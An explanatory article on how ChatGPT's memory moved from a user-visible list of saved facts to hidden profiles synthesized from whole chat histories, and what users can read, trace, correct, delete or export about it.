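# How consumer AI assistants moved from saved memory lists to using whole chat histories, and what users can still inspect

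## How an assistant remembers, and what it means to inspect its memory

Consumer AI assistants are chat programs, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, in which a large language model replies to a person's messages. An assistant has "memory" when something from one conversation affects its replies in a later one. ChatGPT had no memory in 2023, so a user who wanted it to take account of a diet or a job had to explain it again in each new chat. In 2024 OpenAI added a list of short facts that the user could read and delete. From 2025 the major assistants also began to draw on whole past conversations. Memory is now common, and *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of privacy risks in commercial AI agents, lists it in ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok, Mistral's assistant and the companion app Replika. It is on by default in all of them except Mistral's.

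### What the model receives

The model inside an AI assistant keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. Training fixes its weights, the numbers that determine how it continues a text, and chatting does not change them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) notes, for example, that when ChatGPT recalls a user's name, the system has looked the name up in some text and its weights have not changed.

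Even within a single conversation, the model has no record of its own. OpenAI's developer guide describes each text request as "independent and stateless", so the application has to resend the earlier messages with every new one. Anthropic's developer interface for Claude works the same way by default. A developer can even write Claude's earlier replies by hand, and the model has no separate copy to check them against.

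A model's context window is the text it can refer to when it writes a reply. Anthropic's *Context windows* likens it to a working memory. The window holds the user's message, the conversation so far, and text the user never typed, such as the company's standing instructions. A product can also add what it has kept about the user to the window. Companies measure the window's limited space in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Several Claude models accept up to a million tokens, but accuracy and recall get worse as the window fills. A product therefore has to select from, shorten or search years of chats rather than paste them all in.

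### One remark in four places

Suppose that in March a user asks an assistant about visas for remote workers and writes, "I am thinking of moving to Lisbon", but says the move depends on whether their partner can find work there. In June, the user opens a new chat and asks which language course to take. The assistant's answer depends a lot on where the product stored the remark about Lisbon.

The March conversation stays on the company's servers as a chat log, a record of what the user and the assistant wrote. If the user reopens that chat, the product sends the exchange back to the model, which receives the remark word for word, including the mention of the partner. In a new chat, the log by itself adds nothing, so the model would receive only the June question and would probably give general advice about choosing a language.

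A saved memory is a short, separate entry in a list that the user can open. The assistant writes it during the conversation, either on request or because the model picks out a detail as useful. In *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, the programmer Simon Willison got ChatGPT to print its instructions for saving memories. According to those instructions, the saved information will appear as text in future conversations. The entry might read "User is thinking of moving to Lisbon". In June the model would receive that sentence with the rest of the list and could reasonably suggest Portuguese. But the entry omits the condition about the partner, and it would stay in the list long after the user had dropped the idea. *Lessons from Studying Every Memory System*, a talk by Shlok Khemani (2026) based on a year of reverse-engineering consumer assistants, describes an entry about a coming trip to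 Bengaluru that was still entering his context window when he was in San Francisco.

A running profile is a longer text about the user, which the system writes from many chats and gives to the model in each new one. The system revises it between conversations through background synthesis, which OpenAI calls "dreaming". Khemani's ChatGPT profile had almost 4,000 tokens in 16 sections, packed with keywords. Willison found headings such as "Helpful User Insights" in his. In that style, the Lisbon remark might become "Relocating to Lisbon (2026); researching remote-work visas; partner job search". In June, the model would read this among a few thousand tokens on other subjects.

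Along the way, "thinking of moving" has become "relocating". A similar error appeared in a real user's ChatGPT profile. Khemani had asked about Thailand and Turkey as alternatives for one holiday. He went to Thailand and has never been to Turkey, but the profile recorded travel to both, with overlapping dates. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes a related fault, "summarization drift", in which a system drops rarely mentioned details, however important, each time it condenses its history. The partner's job is the kind of detail that could be lost this way. Du illustrates the fault with a hypothetical scenario, not a measurement, in which an agent receives a warning on the first day and has lost it by the third round of condensing.

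With on-demand search, the product retrieves old chats only when a conversation calls for them. Claude's first memory feature, in August 2025, worked this way. The model could search past conversations by topic with one tool and fetch them by date with another. In June it might search for "moving abroad" and get back a passage from the chat of 12 March, with the remark and the condition about the partner both intact. If it answered without searching, it would receive nothing about Lisbon. Any search results become part of the June conversation and its log. Willison welcomed the design because users can see each search on screen. By Khemani's account, though, the search tool added to ChatGPT later returns summarized context rather than the original wording.

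*FORGETMENOT* sorts memory into facts in a dedicated module and information from chat history. Running profiles and on-demand search both belong in the second category, as forms of chat-history reference, the use of past conversations without an entry in the saved list. They are very different for anyone who wants to inspect the memory. When a search is visible, the user can see when the assistant consulted past conversations and can open the one it used. The assistant adds a profile to every new chat without telling the user, and the profile's wording appears in none of the user's conversations.

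### The argument for memory as text

All of this material is text stored outside the weights, and one argument is that this makes it easier to oversee. If an assistant instead learned about its user by adjusting its weights after every chat, the detail about Lisbon would be spread across small changes to a great many numbers, with no sentence to read or entry to delete. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, somebody can delete a harmful document that a system retrieves, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights.

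When memory is stored as text, a person can read what the system has kept. Someone who has the March and June versions can compare them and find where "thinking of" disappeared. An operator can erase the line or restore the older version without changing the model. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory designs, also rates memory outside the model's parameters highest for supporting provenance, permissions and deletion logs, and memory inside them lowest for supporting audit and deletion.

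Storing memory as text, rather than changing the model's weights, also helps people who test models for safety. The model they tested is still the one people are talking to, and they can look at the text the product has added. However, a test with an empty memory is weak evidence about how the model replies with a full profile in its context window.

Memory can lie outside the weights without being text. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes "latent memory", in which a system carries information forward in the model's internal states. Designers may want it because it can keep finer detail and add little delay, but a person cannot read it. Khemani's investigations found text profiles in both ChatGPT and Claude, and he leaves open whether personal memory will one day move into the weights, partly because training a model for each person is expensive. The word "support" also needs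 qualifying, because Han and colleagues compare types of design. A text store makes it possible for a company to keep a deletion log, but does not ensure that the company keeps one or lets anybody see it.

### Readable, shown and used

The argument tends to treat three claims as one: that the text is readable in principle, that someone gets to see it, and that what they see is what the model used. The first can be true without the second, and the second without the third.

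The Lisbon line in the profile is in plain English, so anyone who had it could read it. But for more than a year ChatGPT's settings had no page that displayed the profile, and Khemani got his by prompting the model to print it, which sometimes took several tries. Whether the record can be inspected also depends on who wants to inspect it. A company's engineers, the user, an employer and a court may each have access to different parts, and giving one of them access doesn't give it to the others.

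A settings page may also differ from the text the model receives. In June 2026 ChatGPT gained a memory summary page, which OpenAI's announcement, *Dreaming*, describes as a summary of the memories that background synthesis has produced. Khemani points out that the profile is already a summary of the user's chats, so the page is a summary of a summary. It might show "You are interested in living abroad" while the model receives "Relocating to Lisbon (2026)". If the Lisbon entry were wrong, the user would see nothing on the page to correct, and the error would remain.

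Even an exact copy of the context window does not show which parts of it affected the reply. The Lisbon line could be present during a chat about soup and make no difference to the recipe, or it could lead the model to suggest salt cod. Some products add source labels under a reply, which name a past chat, memory or file used to personalize it. OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, warns that these labels may not show every factor that shaped a response. A more direct test is to ask the same question with and without the line and compare the replies.

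Seeing what a memory contains also doesn't tell users how the contents got there. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) ran a companion agent named Lita for about a month with nine of their colleagues, who could list what it remembered and inferred about them at any time. Lita was designed to match each new observation with similar earlier ones and raise its confidence in those that recurred. This never happened in two of its three memory layers, because the matching software split text at spaces and the entries were in Japanese, which doesn't put spaces between words. The store that modelled users' habits and interests discarded 73.6% of its observations.

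The participants noticed no such breakdown. They rated Lita's recall of earlier talk above the midpoint of the scale, which was fair, because the layer that held plain facts worked. They rated its understanding of their interests at the midpoint. A study of nine colleagues and one home-built agent cannot show how common such faults are, and the ratings are too few to rely on. But the technical finding does not depend on the ratings. The users' list showed its current contents but no history of what the software had discarded, and Ikeda and Ishikawa found the fault only because they had the write logs and the source code.

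### Five questions for a product

Memory legibility is how well a person can read what an assistant remembers, trace where it came from, and change or erase it knowing what effect that will have. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are good cases to study because their changes are well documented. The companies publish launch posts and help pages, and outsiders such as Khemani have worked out much of what reaches the models. The three assistants can be compared on five questions.

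1. **Can the user see the text the model reads?** A page with the same words as the context window answers this fully. A paraphrase answers it in part, and the user usually has no means of telling how large a part.

2. **Can the user trace it to a chat?** Someone who finds "Relocating to Lisbon" needs the March conversation to tell whether the system misread a remark or the user has forgotten making one. When OpenAI introduced saved memories, in OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, it stated that they "aren't linked to specific conversations".

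3. **Can the user change it?** Rewriting the line oneself is different from asking the system to rewrite it. In the version of Claude that Khemani studied, a request for an edit set off a new synthesis of the whole profile, so the user had to go back and read the outcome. An instruction not to mention Lisbon is weaker again, since the remark can stay in storage.

4. **Can the user delete it with a known result?** The remark may exist as a log, an entry and a line in a profile at the same time. OpenAI tells users that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory made from it, and that deleting the memory leaves the chat. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* gives a similar warning for Claude's current design, in which memory entries outlast the conversation they came from. The result is known only if the company states which copies go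 and when.

5. **Can the user take a copy for an outside check?** A data export is the file of personal data that a user can request from the company. If it includes the memory as well as the chats, a researcher can compare the two without the company's help. The researchers behind *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) did so with exports from ChatGPT users, in which they identified 2,050 memory entries and the messages that had triggered them. An export with the chats alone would show that the user once wrote "thinking of", and give no sign that the assistant had since recorded a move.

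## ChatGPT's saved memories, 2024: a list the user could read and delete

OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT on 13 February 2024 with a small portion of free users and subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan. The closest earlier feature was custom instructions, introduced in July 2023, which let users tell ChatGPT what it should know about them and how it should answer. Users had to write and update those instructions themselves. With memory, the model wrote notes about the user, who could read them and delete any they didn't want.

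According to OpenAI's release notes, all Plus users outside Europe and Korea received ChatGPT's memory feature on 29 April 2024. Quartz reported that it was on by default. Free, Team and Enterprise accounts followed on 5 September, and this wider access was the main change that month. OpenAI's announcement also lists under September a notice that appears when the memory changes, with a link to the full list, but the notice already existed in April. Thurrott quoted OpenAI's description of it that month, and 9to5Google described a "memory updated" tag in OpenAI's demonstration at the time.

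### How a remark became an entry

ChatGPT saved a memory when a user told it to, as in "remember that I'm vegetarian", and sometimes when the user only mentioned a fact. In one of OpenAI's first examples, a parent mentions that their toddler loves jellyfish, without asking ChatGPT to remember it. When the parent later wants help with the child's birthday card, ChatGPT suggests a jellyfish in a party hat.

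The model then called a tool, meaning it wrote a message in a set form that the surrounding software recognizes and acts on. Willison found that this tool was called "bio". According to the description he extracted, the model had to address a message to the tool and write whatever information it selected to save. The description did not specify a format or an expiry date, or distinguish plans from settled facts. If a user wrote "I am thinking of moving to Lisbon", the saved entry could keep or drop "thinking of", depending on how the model phrased it.

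Some entries recorded things few people would think to save. One entry collected for *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* recorded that the user had not known what a Gantt chart was and then learned that it is a project-management tool.

The model saved entries without requiring the user's approval. The "Memory updated" notice appeared with the reply after the model had saved an entry, so a user who disliked the entry had to remove it.

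From then on, by Khemani's account, ChatGPT put the whole list into the context window of every conversation. Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You* (2025), a blog post by Johann Rehberger, shows example entries listed in order, each with its date, including one from 4 May 2025 about a user who lives in Seattle. ChatGPT did not select the relevant entries first, so a question about a spreadsheet formula would reach the model together with Lisbon, the vegetarian diet and everything else on the list. The list also had a maximum size, and users could reach what OpenAI calls a "memory full" state.

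### Entries that nobody asked for

OpenAI has been inconsistent about whether ChatGPT saves memories only when asked. In February 2024 it told users that they could ask ChatGPT to remember something or "let it pick up details itself". Yet its help page *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* defines saved memories as details the user has explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember. In late 2025, OpenAI's *Memory FAQ* first described them as details "you’ve directly told ChatGPT to remember", then said a few sentences later that ChatGPT might save useful information without a request.

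The model added almost all saved memories without being asked. Users requested fewer than one in twenty, both in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* and in a larger audit, *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026).

When ChatGPT saves details without being asked, private subjects matter most. When the test began, OpenAI said it was taking steps to steer ChatGPT away from "proactively remembering sensitive information", such as health details, unless the user explicitly asked. The later FAQ said more firmly that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT not to do so. Training makes a behavior less likely but doesn't block it as a filter would, and both audits found health details among the entries. Popular Science advised its readers not to tell ChatGPT anything really sensitive, whether or not it ended up in memory.

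### Reading, deleting and switching off

From the start of the test, users could read the list in ChatGPT's settings, delete a single entry or clear everything. They could also ask ChatGPT in a chat what it remembered, or tell it to forget something.

Opening the list was a better way to check what ChatGPT had saved than asking the model. By May 2025, ChatGPT was also giving the model other information about users. When Rehberger had the model print what it received, it sometimes placed items from that other information among the saved memories. A model generates new text when it describes its own memory, so it can make mistakes that a stored list would not contain.

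Turning memory off stopped ChatGPT from using saved entries or adding new ones, but did not delete existing entries. For a single conversation, the user could open a temporary chat, in which ChatGPT neither used the list nor added to it. Temporary chats did not appear in the user's history, and OpenAI did not train its models on them.

In October 2025 OpenAI let Plus and Pro users search their list of saved memories, sort it by age, view earlier versions by date and restore one. ChatGPT also began to rank the memories by factors such as how recent a detail was and how often the user talked about the subject. It moved the less important ones "to the background", where the settings page showed them in gray, and users could override its choice.

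The ranking kept the list from filling up but made it harder to interpret. The FAQ described saved memories as "always considered in future responses" unless the user deleted them, but it also described moving some into the background. A user could not tell from the FAQ whether the model still received a gray entry.

### Why deleting a chat left its memory in place

OpenAI kept the entries in what the FAQ called a "notepad", separate from the chat history. If a user deleted the March chat about visas, the Lisbon entry remained and kept appearing in new conversations. In 2024, OpenAI explained this by saying that memories evolve as people use ChatGPT. ChatGPT could update an entry or combine it with another, so one entry might draw on several chats, and deleting one of them would not necessarily mean the entry should be deleted too.

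Because saved memories are stored separately from chats, people can clear out old chats without losing the diet they asked ChatGPT to remember. But if a user deletes a chat because it was too personal, any remark ChatGPT saved from it stays in the memory list, where they may not think to look. OpenAI's staff sometimes made deletion sound simpler. In Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025), Samir Ahmed, who led OpenAI's personalization team, listed the options as deleting a memory in settings, deleting an associated chat, or telling ChatGPT what to remember. Deleting a chat makes sense for information ChatGPT draws from past chats, which it was also using by then, but it does not remove a saved memory.

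Deleting an entry left the original chat in place, along with any later replies that had used the entry, such as one beginning "Since you live in San Francisco…". In 2024 ChatGPT didn't yet consult old chats, so deleting the entry was enough to keep the fact out of new ones. To erase the fact altogether, the user had to delete the entry and every chat that mentioned it.

### Stale entries and the work of upkeep

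Metz (2024) wrote in *ChatGPT is going to start remembering personal details about you now* that ChatGPT might remember details such as an avocado allergy "indefinitely". Keeping a detail indefinitely suits an allergy, which may last for life, but not a travel plan.

Khemani's entry about a trip to Bengaluru was correct when ChatGPT wrote it, but the model kept receiving it after it was out of date. This happened because the system didn't set end dates for entries or recheck them. Khemani also objected that seeing each memory as ChatGPT made it left users feeling responsible for managing the list during a conversation.

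OpenAI made similar criticisms in June 2026, when it introduced the system that turned the list into a "legacy" option. It compared the old design to a person who took a few notes and forgot everything else. It also described how memories went stale, with the example of a user who asks for a dinner recommendation in Singapore and whom ChatGPT still assumes is there after they have flown home. OpenAI, which had a replacement to promote, said that saved memories had relied on strong cues such as an instruction to remember. That is hard to reconcile with the audits, in which users rarely gave such an instruction. Its point about staleness is more convincing, because Khemani had found the same problem in his own account.

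The Bengaluru entry also shows how easily a user could correct the list. Khemani could read the sentence, see that it was out of date and delete it from the menu beside it. The false trip to Turkey in his running profile was much harder to find, because he first had to get ChatGPT to print the profile. In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, Willison (2025) defended the old list because it had made him feel in control. He could see exactly what ChatGPT was recording and delete whatever would not help his later prompts.

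Maintaining the list probably took most people little time. The 65 users whose entries *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* analyzed had about 32 each, and a person can read 32 sentences in a few minutes. But users have to remember to check the list. Even Khemani still had the Bengaluru entry on his, though he may have kept it as an example for the talk. The list also doesn't show what the model left out. If the Lisbon entry omits the condition about the partner's job, the user will notice only if they remember mentioning it.

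### The five questions put to the list

As far as outsiders could establish, the original list let users see the text given to the model. The settings page showed the entries, and the text that Rehberger extracted had the same kind of short sentences with dates in front. The list was also easy for an intruder to read, and Popular Science warned that someone who got into the account could go through the memories.

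Tracing an entry to its chat was much harder. The settings page did not link "User is thinking of moving to Lisbon" to the March conversation it came from, but the data export did contain the connection. Each time the model saved something, a message from the bio tool appeared in the chat's record, just after the user's message. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* relied on these messages, and a user with some programming skill could have used them too.

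In 2024, users could delete a saved memory but not rewrite it by hand. They could tell ChatGPT that a fact had changed, but the model still chose the wording, so they had to open the list to see what it had written. In 2025, OpenAI added a version history that let Plus and Pro users undo a bad change. According to OpenAI's current help page, users can edit a saved memory directly where that control is available.

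Deleting an entry had a fairly clear result, because OpenAI named the copies that would remain and set a 30-day limit on any log it kept of the deleted entry. But OpenAI could train its models on memories from personal accounts unless the user opted out, and deleting an entry afterwards would not undo the training. OpenAI also kept older copies of the list for its version history, and the FAQ did not explain whether deleting an entry removed it from those copies.

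A user could export much of the evidence needed for an outside check, because the exported chats included the wording of each saved entry next to the user's own words. But the export recorded what the model had saved over time, which could differ from the current list. If the user had deleted the Lisbon entry in settings, the message that created it could still be in the file.

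## ChatGPT begins to use all past chats, 2025: a profile without a page to read it

On 10 April 2025 OpenAI changed ChatGPT so that it could draw on all of a user's past conversations, whether or not it had saved a memory from them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the change pointed toward "ai systems that get to know you over your life" (post reproduced in Neowin's *ChatGPT gets big memory upgrade*). Subscribers to the Plus and more expensive Pro plans got the feature first. They could still open their list of saved memories, but the settings had no such list for what ChatGPT took from the rest of their chats.

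The announcement was easy to miss. Willison thought the closest thing to an official announcement was a post from OpenAI's X account. OpenAI also added a dated note to its February 2024 memory announcement. But in its *ChatGPT release notes*, the first entry about using past chats in this way is from 8 May. The entry for 10 April covers the retirement of GPT-4, an older model.

### Subscribers first, then free users

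OpenAI did not initially offer the feature in the European Economic Area, the UK or Switzerland. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Memory Update* guessed that data privacy laws were the reason. On OpenAI's forum, in the thread *ChatGPT can now reference all past conversations* (2025), a free user in the Czech Republic wanted to pay for Plus to get the feature and complained that it wasn't available there.

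European subscribers got the feature on 8 May, but it stayed off until they turned it on in settings. Elsewhere, OpenAI turned it on for Plus and Pro users who already had memory enabled and left it off for those who had opted out. An American who had turned on memory in 2024 so that ChatGPT would remember they were vegetarian therefore got a much broader feature without making a new decision.

On 3 June, free users began to get what OpenAI called a "lightweight version". It drew on their recent conversations for "short term continuity", while subscribers got "a longer term understanding of the user". The Decoder's *OpenAI brings longer-term memory feature to free ChatGPT users* (2025) explained that ChatGPT recalled only recent chats for free users. A remark about Lisbon in March might therefore affect a subscriber's chat in June but not a free user's. OpenAI's note did not define how recent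 a chat had to be.

### Two switches

Search Engine Journal found two memory checkboxes on the settings page, which had previously had one. "Reference saved memories" controlled the list, and "Reference chat history" controlled what ChatGPT drew from past conversations. According to OpenAI, users could turn on both, neither or saved memories alone, but they could not use chat history without saved memories. Anyone who preferred the 2024 arrangement could turn off chat history and keep their list.

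Saved memories stay in the list when the user stops ChatGPT from using them. But when the user turns off chat history, OpenAI schedules the details it has derived from old conversations for deletion within 30 days, according to its current help page. The chats themselves remain, and ChatGPT may derive new information from them if the user later turns memory back on. A line such as "Relocating to Lisbon" should therefore disappear within 30 days, but the March conversation could produce it again in the autumn.

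The 30-day rule gives users a date by which the derived text should be gone, but in 2025 they could not confirm the deletion because ChatGPT had no page showing that text. Even if the model stopped mentioning Lisbon, the line might still be stored. The model might no longer receive it, or might have no reason to use it.

Users who turned off chat history also could not use some later features. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced Pulse, which researches topics overnight and gives Pro users a personal briefing. It required both kinds of memory, as did a personalized review of the year that OpenAI offered that December.

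### What OpenAI explained in 2025 and in 2026

At launch, OpenAI described the new part of memory as "insights ChatGPT gathers from past chats to improve future ones". It said that details from past chats could change as ChatGPT updated what was helpful to remember, and advised users to use saved memories for anything they always wanted it to keep. OpenAI did not say in these explanations what form ChatGPT kept the insights in, how often it revised them or how much of them the model received.

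VentureBeat's *ChatGPT’s memory can now reference all past conversations* reported that the context would not be "stored or shown in the settings page like saved memories are", and Search Engine Journal described it as "not accessible or tweakable". A reader could easily have concluded that ChatGPT kept nothing beyond the chats and consulted them when needed. The name "Reference chat history" fits that reading, and Willison first guessed that ChatGPT searched for relevant conversations when answering each prompt.

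OpenAI described the 2025 memory system more clearly in June 2026, when it announced a new one. It said the April 2025 update had introduced "the first version of dreaming", a background process that used chat history to curate memories. It labeled the 2025 arrangement "Saved memories + Dreaming V0". By then, the background process had been part of ChatGPT for almost 14 months.

In its 2026 announcement, OpenAI wrote that it could only now offer free users dreaming at an acceptable quality, after cutting the computing power needed to serve it to about a fifth. The lighter version that free users got in 2025 therefore probably used recent chats without a running profile. OpenAI also conceded that the first version of dreaming "was never sufficient as a standalone memory system", so it had kept the saved list alongside it.

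### The profile that outsiders reconstructed

OpenAI confirmed the background process in its announcement, but the details of its output come from users who got ChatGPT to print the text. Willison published extracts from his profile in May 2025. The profile's four parts covered how he liked ChatGPT to answer, what he had talked about, the conclusions drawn about him, and how he used the product.

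The part on Willison's preferences described him as playful in tone but always expecting practical content. It mentioned his requests for characters such as "a Russian-accented walrus" and recorded that he often asked for recalculations and other sources. The part on past subjects covered June 2024 to April 2025 in long, dense paragraphs about databases, programming languages and the energy use of AI. One passage listed carbon footprint analyses for "AI usage, orchestras, and electric vehicles" without explaining why orchestras were included. Willison told his readers that he had compared the emissions from training a language model with those from sending a symphony orchestra on tour.

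The conclusions about him came with evidence and dates. One entry placed him in Half Moon Bay, California, citing discussions of local elections, restaurants, nature and travel plans between June and October 2024. Others described a fondness for pelicans and an interest in cocktails, including his tests of prickly pear syrup. The date ranges would have helped him find the original chats, but the entries did not name or link to specific chats.

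The final part consisted mainly of usage statistics, including Willison's device, approximate location, account age in weeks, average message length and the share of his conversations that had used each model. It sorted his last 121 messages by topic and rated 30 of them as "good interaction quality" and nine as "bad interaction quality". The printout did not define good or bad, or explain why the other 82 had neither rating. Willison had never written these ratings in a chat, so someone who read his entire chat history would not find them.

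Khemani's later profile had 16 sections and almost 4,000 tokens, covering his personal life, current work and travels. He observed that ChatGPT updated it every few days, and he explained the design by its costs. The company pays for computing each time the system revises a profile and each time the model processes it at the start of a conversation. A longer profile makes every conversation more expensive, and more frequent revisions keep it current but cost more. These costs help to explain why ChatGPT condensed years of chats into a few thousand tokens and did not revise the profile after every conversation.

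The model also received some recent messages directly. In September 2025, *Claude Memory* (Willison, 2025) reported Khemani's finding that ChatGPT gave the model a dated list of recent conversations, with their topics and some of the user's messages, but none of the assistant's replies. This eased one of Willison's worries. When a model gets stuck on a programming bug, he starts a new chat to get rid of its mistaken reasoning, and he had worried that memory would carry the mistakes over.

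Together, these accounts describe a loop in which the profile affects each new conversation, which can then provide material for the profile's next revision. Khemani regards this as a form of learning that leaves the model's weights unchanged. The loop could also preserve mistakes. If a false detail in the profile led ChatGPT to ask about it, and the user went along with the question, the exchange might look like new evidence for that detail when the profile was next revised.

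### What a printed profile can prove

A printed profile is good evidence that information from outside the current chat reached the model. ChatGPT could not have guessed the prickly pear syrup or the exact build number of Willison's iPhone app from a request to print text. The profile's statistics also included the entry "2 days in the last 1 day" for his activity, which is impossible as written but could result from software counting two calendar dates within 24 hours. A model making up a plausible figure would be less likely to produce that entry.

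The layout is weaker evidence, because Willison's request already contained the section headings and the model would probably have repeated them even if the text it received had been arranged differently. The wording is also uncertain. A model told to copy a long text word for word may shorten it, merge two entries or skip one, and its answer will look just as complete. Repeating the request in several new chats would help check the wording, since a model that returned the same long passage each time was probably copying it. If the versions differed, at least one was inexact.

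Even a perfect copy would show only what the product put in the context window, not what else OpenAI had stored, which chats went into the synthesis or how often it ran. Khemani estimated that it ran every few days from watching his own account, and OpenAI has not promised that schedule.

Other attempts to work out the design produced different results. *How ChatGPT stores memories about you*, by deepakness, summarizes an investigation by Manthan Gupta, who listed long-term facts about the user and a summary of recent conversations made up of titles and snippets. His list doesn't include a 16-section profile, unless the "facts" are that profile. *Field Notes from working with a Semi-Amnesiac Oracle*, by j0lian, calls saved memories "memory fields". That name comes from the model's own description and could be a real label or a phrase the model produced when asked.

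OpenAI may have changed the design between these investigations, or given different accounts different versions. The model may also have left things out. The outside investigators agree that ChatGPT automatically added information from earlier conversations to new ones, which makes that finding more reliable than the details of any one printout. OpenAI's later account also supports the existence of a synthesized profile, but doesn't confirm its exact length, headings or wording.

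### The Half Moon Bay sign

Shortly after the April launch, Willison uploaded a photo of his dog Cleo and asked ChatGPT to dress her in a pelican costume. The picture had the costume, but it also had a flying pelican, the sea and a large blue sign he hadn't asked for, reading "Half Moon Bay".

When he asked about the sign, ChatGPT gave two reasons: it suited the setting of the original photo, and he had mentioned being in Half Moon Bay before. The second reason was a useful lead but not proof, because a model writes such an explanation after the picture exists and can produce a believable reason without any record of what caused the sign. The profile he later printed did place him in Half Moon Bay, but he printed it some weeks after making the picture, and the town's name could also have come from a saved memory or a recent message.

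He could have tested the explanation by giving ChatGPT the same photo and request several times in temporary chats, which did not use memory, and several times in ordinary ones. He would have needed several attempts of each because an image model can produce different pictures from the same request. If a sign appeared only in the ordinary chats, that would suggest memory was the cause, but it would not show which entry was responsible.

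Willison told ChatGPT to remove the sign, and the next picture had neither the sign nor the flying pelican, but this fixed only that picture. The entry about where he lived was accurate, so he had nothing to correct. He needed a way to let ChatGPT use his location for a restaurant search and ignore it for a picture of his dog, but the settings did not offer that choice. To remove the location from memory altogether, he would have had to find every chat that revealed it, including those about elections, restaurants and pelicans, or turn off chat history.

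ChatGPT's use of past chats also interfered with Willison's research. He wanted to test how well a model could work out where a photo had been taken, and gave ChatGPT an ambiguous picture of his neighborhood. He then realized that it could get his location, Half Moon Bay, from earlier chats, and had to start the experiment again. Unlike the sign, this influence could have gone unnoticed, because a correct answer would have looked like skill in reading photographs.

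In other cases, users can see a mistake but can't tell what caused it. A reporter for Axios asked ChatGPT to make a picture of them from what it remembered, and it added a wedding ring, although the reporter was no longer married. An old chat might have mentioned a spouse, or the image model might have added the ring without using memory. Because the profile was hidden, the reporter could not check it for an outdated entry about a marriage.

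### The trip to Turkey

Khemani had the opposite problem. His profile contained a false entry about a trip to Turkey, which he had considered but never taken. He didn't report any strange answer that led him to the entry, and someone who hadn't printed the profile would have had no reason to look for the mistake.

The error came from two sets of conversations, one about Turkey and one about Thailand. Khemani and his partner chose Thailand in person, so the decision never appeared in his chats, and background synthesis recorded both options as trips. His email contained flight and hotel bookings for Thailand, but the system did not use them to correct the profile after he connected his email account to ChatGPT.

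Khemani accepts that an assistant cannot know about a conversation that took place outside it, but he objects that ChatGPT did not ask whether he had really taken both trips, even though the entries had overlapping dates. He thinks a language model can notice such a conflict, and he blames the product's design for turning uncertainty into a confident statement.

Khemani could find the cause because he remembered the two sets of chats, but fixing the error was harder because he could not edit the profile directly. OpenAI told users that they could ask ChatGPT in conversation to change what it had stored about them, so he could have written that he had never been to Turkey. But ChatGPT might have saved that statement in the separate memory list and left the trip in the profile, giving the model two contradictory entries. To find out whether the correction had worked, he would have had to wait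 for the profile's next revision and print it again.

Deleting the conversation about Turkey would have removed the apparent evidence, along with any useful advice in it. OpenAI warns on its current help page that deletions and memory updates can take time to take effect, but gives no deadline for removing a line derived from one deleted chat. The 30-day limit on derived information applies when the user turns off chat history altogether.

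### Deleting chats, asking the model and keeping projects apart

Besides the switch, users had several ways to influence what ChatGPT used, such as deleting old conversations, but none let them open the profile. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a deleted chat disappears from the account immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. The exceptions are data OpenAI has already separated from the account and stripped of identifying details, and data it must keep longer for security or legal reasons.

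Willison suggested the less drastic measure of archiving silly conversations so that they would not influence later ones. OpenAI currently tells users who want to remove remembered information to clear it from "regular and archived chats", which makes it doubtful that archiving is enough. The behavior may have changed after May 2025, or OpenAI may simply be cautious in its instructions. Archiving does not shorten the time that OpenAI keeps a chat, and a user who could not see the profile had little chance of learning whether archiving had kept the chat out of memory.

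Users could also ask ChatGPT what it remembered. Search Engine Journal's writer tried this and got an accurate description, including an interest in brewing coffee that he hadn't mentioned for months. This was evidence of long recall, but not that the description was complete, because the model determined what to include. ChatGPT also could not answer when Willison asked how to opt out of the new memory.

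Temporary chats worked well for a single question but badly for a long piece of work, because each one started with no memory of earlier chats. In May, Willison asked for memory that worked only within a project, ChatGPT's name for a group of chats with shared files and instructions. His example was a woodworking course taught by a pangolin, where ChatGPT would remember the earlier lessons but keep the pangolin out of his other conversations.

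OpenAI introduced project-only memory on 22 August 2025. In a project with this option, ChatGPT could use the project's other conversations but not memories saved outside it, and it carried nothing from the project into chats elsewhere. Willison welcomed the option as the feature he had most wanted. At first the option worked only on the website and in the Windows app, and users had to choose it when they created a project.

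Project-only memory would have kept Half Moon Bay out of a picture project if Willison had not mentioned the town there. It could also have kept holiday planning out of Khemani's general profile. But both men would have needed to foresee the problem and set up a project first. The feature also did not show what ChatGPT had derived from each project's conversations, so a false trip inside a travel project could have remained just as hard to find.

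In January 2026 OpenAI made it easier for subscribers to trace some memories. When a user asked about a detail from an old conversation, ChatGPT could find it more reliably and list any past chats it had used as sources, so the user could open them. A picture of a dog with an unexpected sign was a different case, because the user had not asked ChatGPT to look for anything. OpenAI did not add a summary page for the background memories until June.

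### How strong is the objection about control?

Willison complained that the new feature "removes that control completely". He meant control over the context window, which he regards as the most important part of getting good results from a language model. An old joke in his chat history could affect a serious task without his knowing.

"Completely" is too strong a description of the settings, because users could switch the feature off, delete chats or use temporary ones. It was close to right about choosing which facts the model received in an ordinary chat. In July 2025 OpenAI's Samir Ahmed told Axios, "Your memories are only visible to you." That was true of the saved list, but users could not see their own running profile in settings.

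Willison had feared that one foolish conversation about a Russian walrus would have too much influence on his profile. After reading it, he was less worried about its quality and found that the model had "quite good taste" in how it edited his past chats into a summary. The profile mentioned the walrus briefly, as a sign of his sense of humor, among much longer passages about his work. This is evidence that the system selected old remarks by importance rather than simply collecting them.

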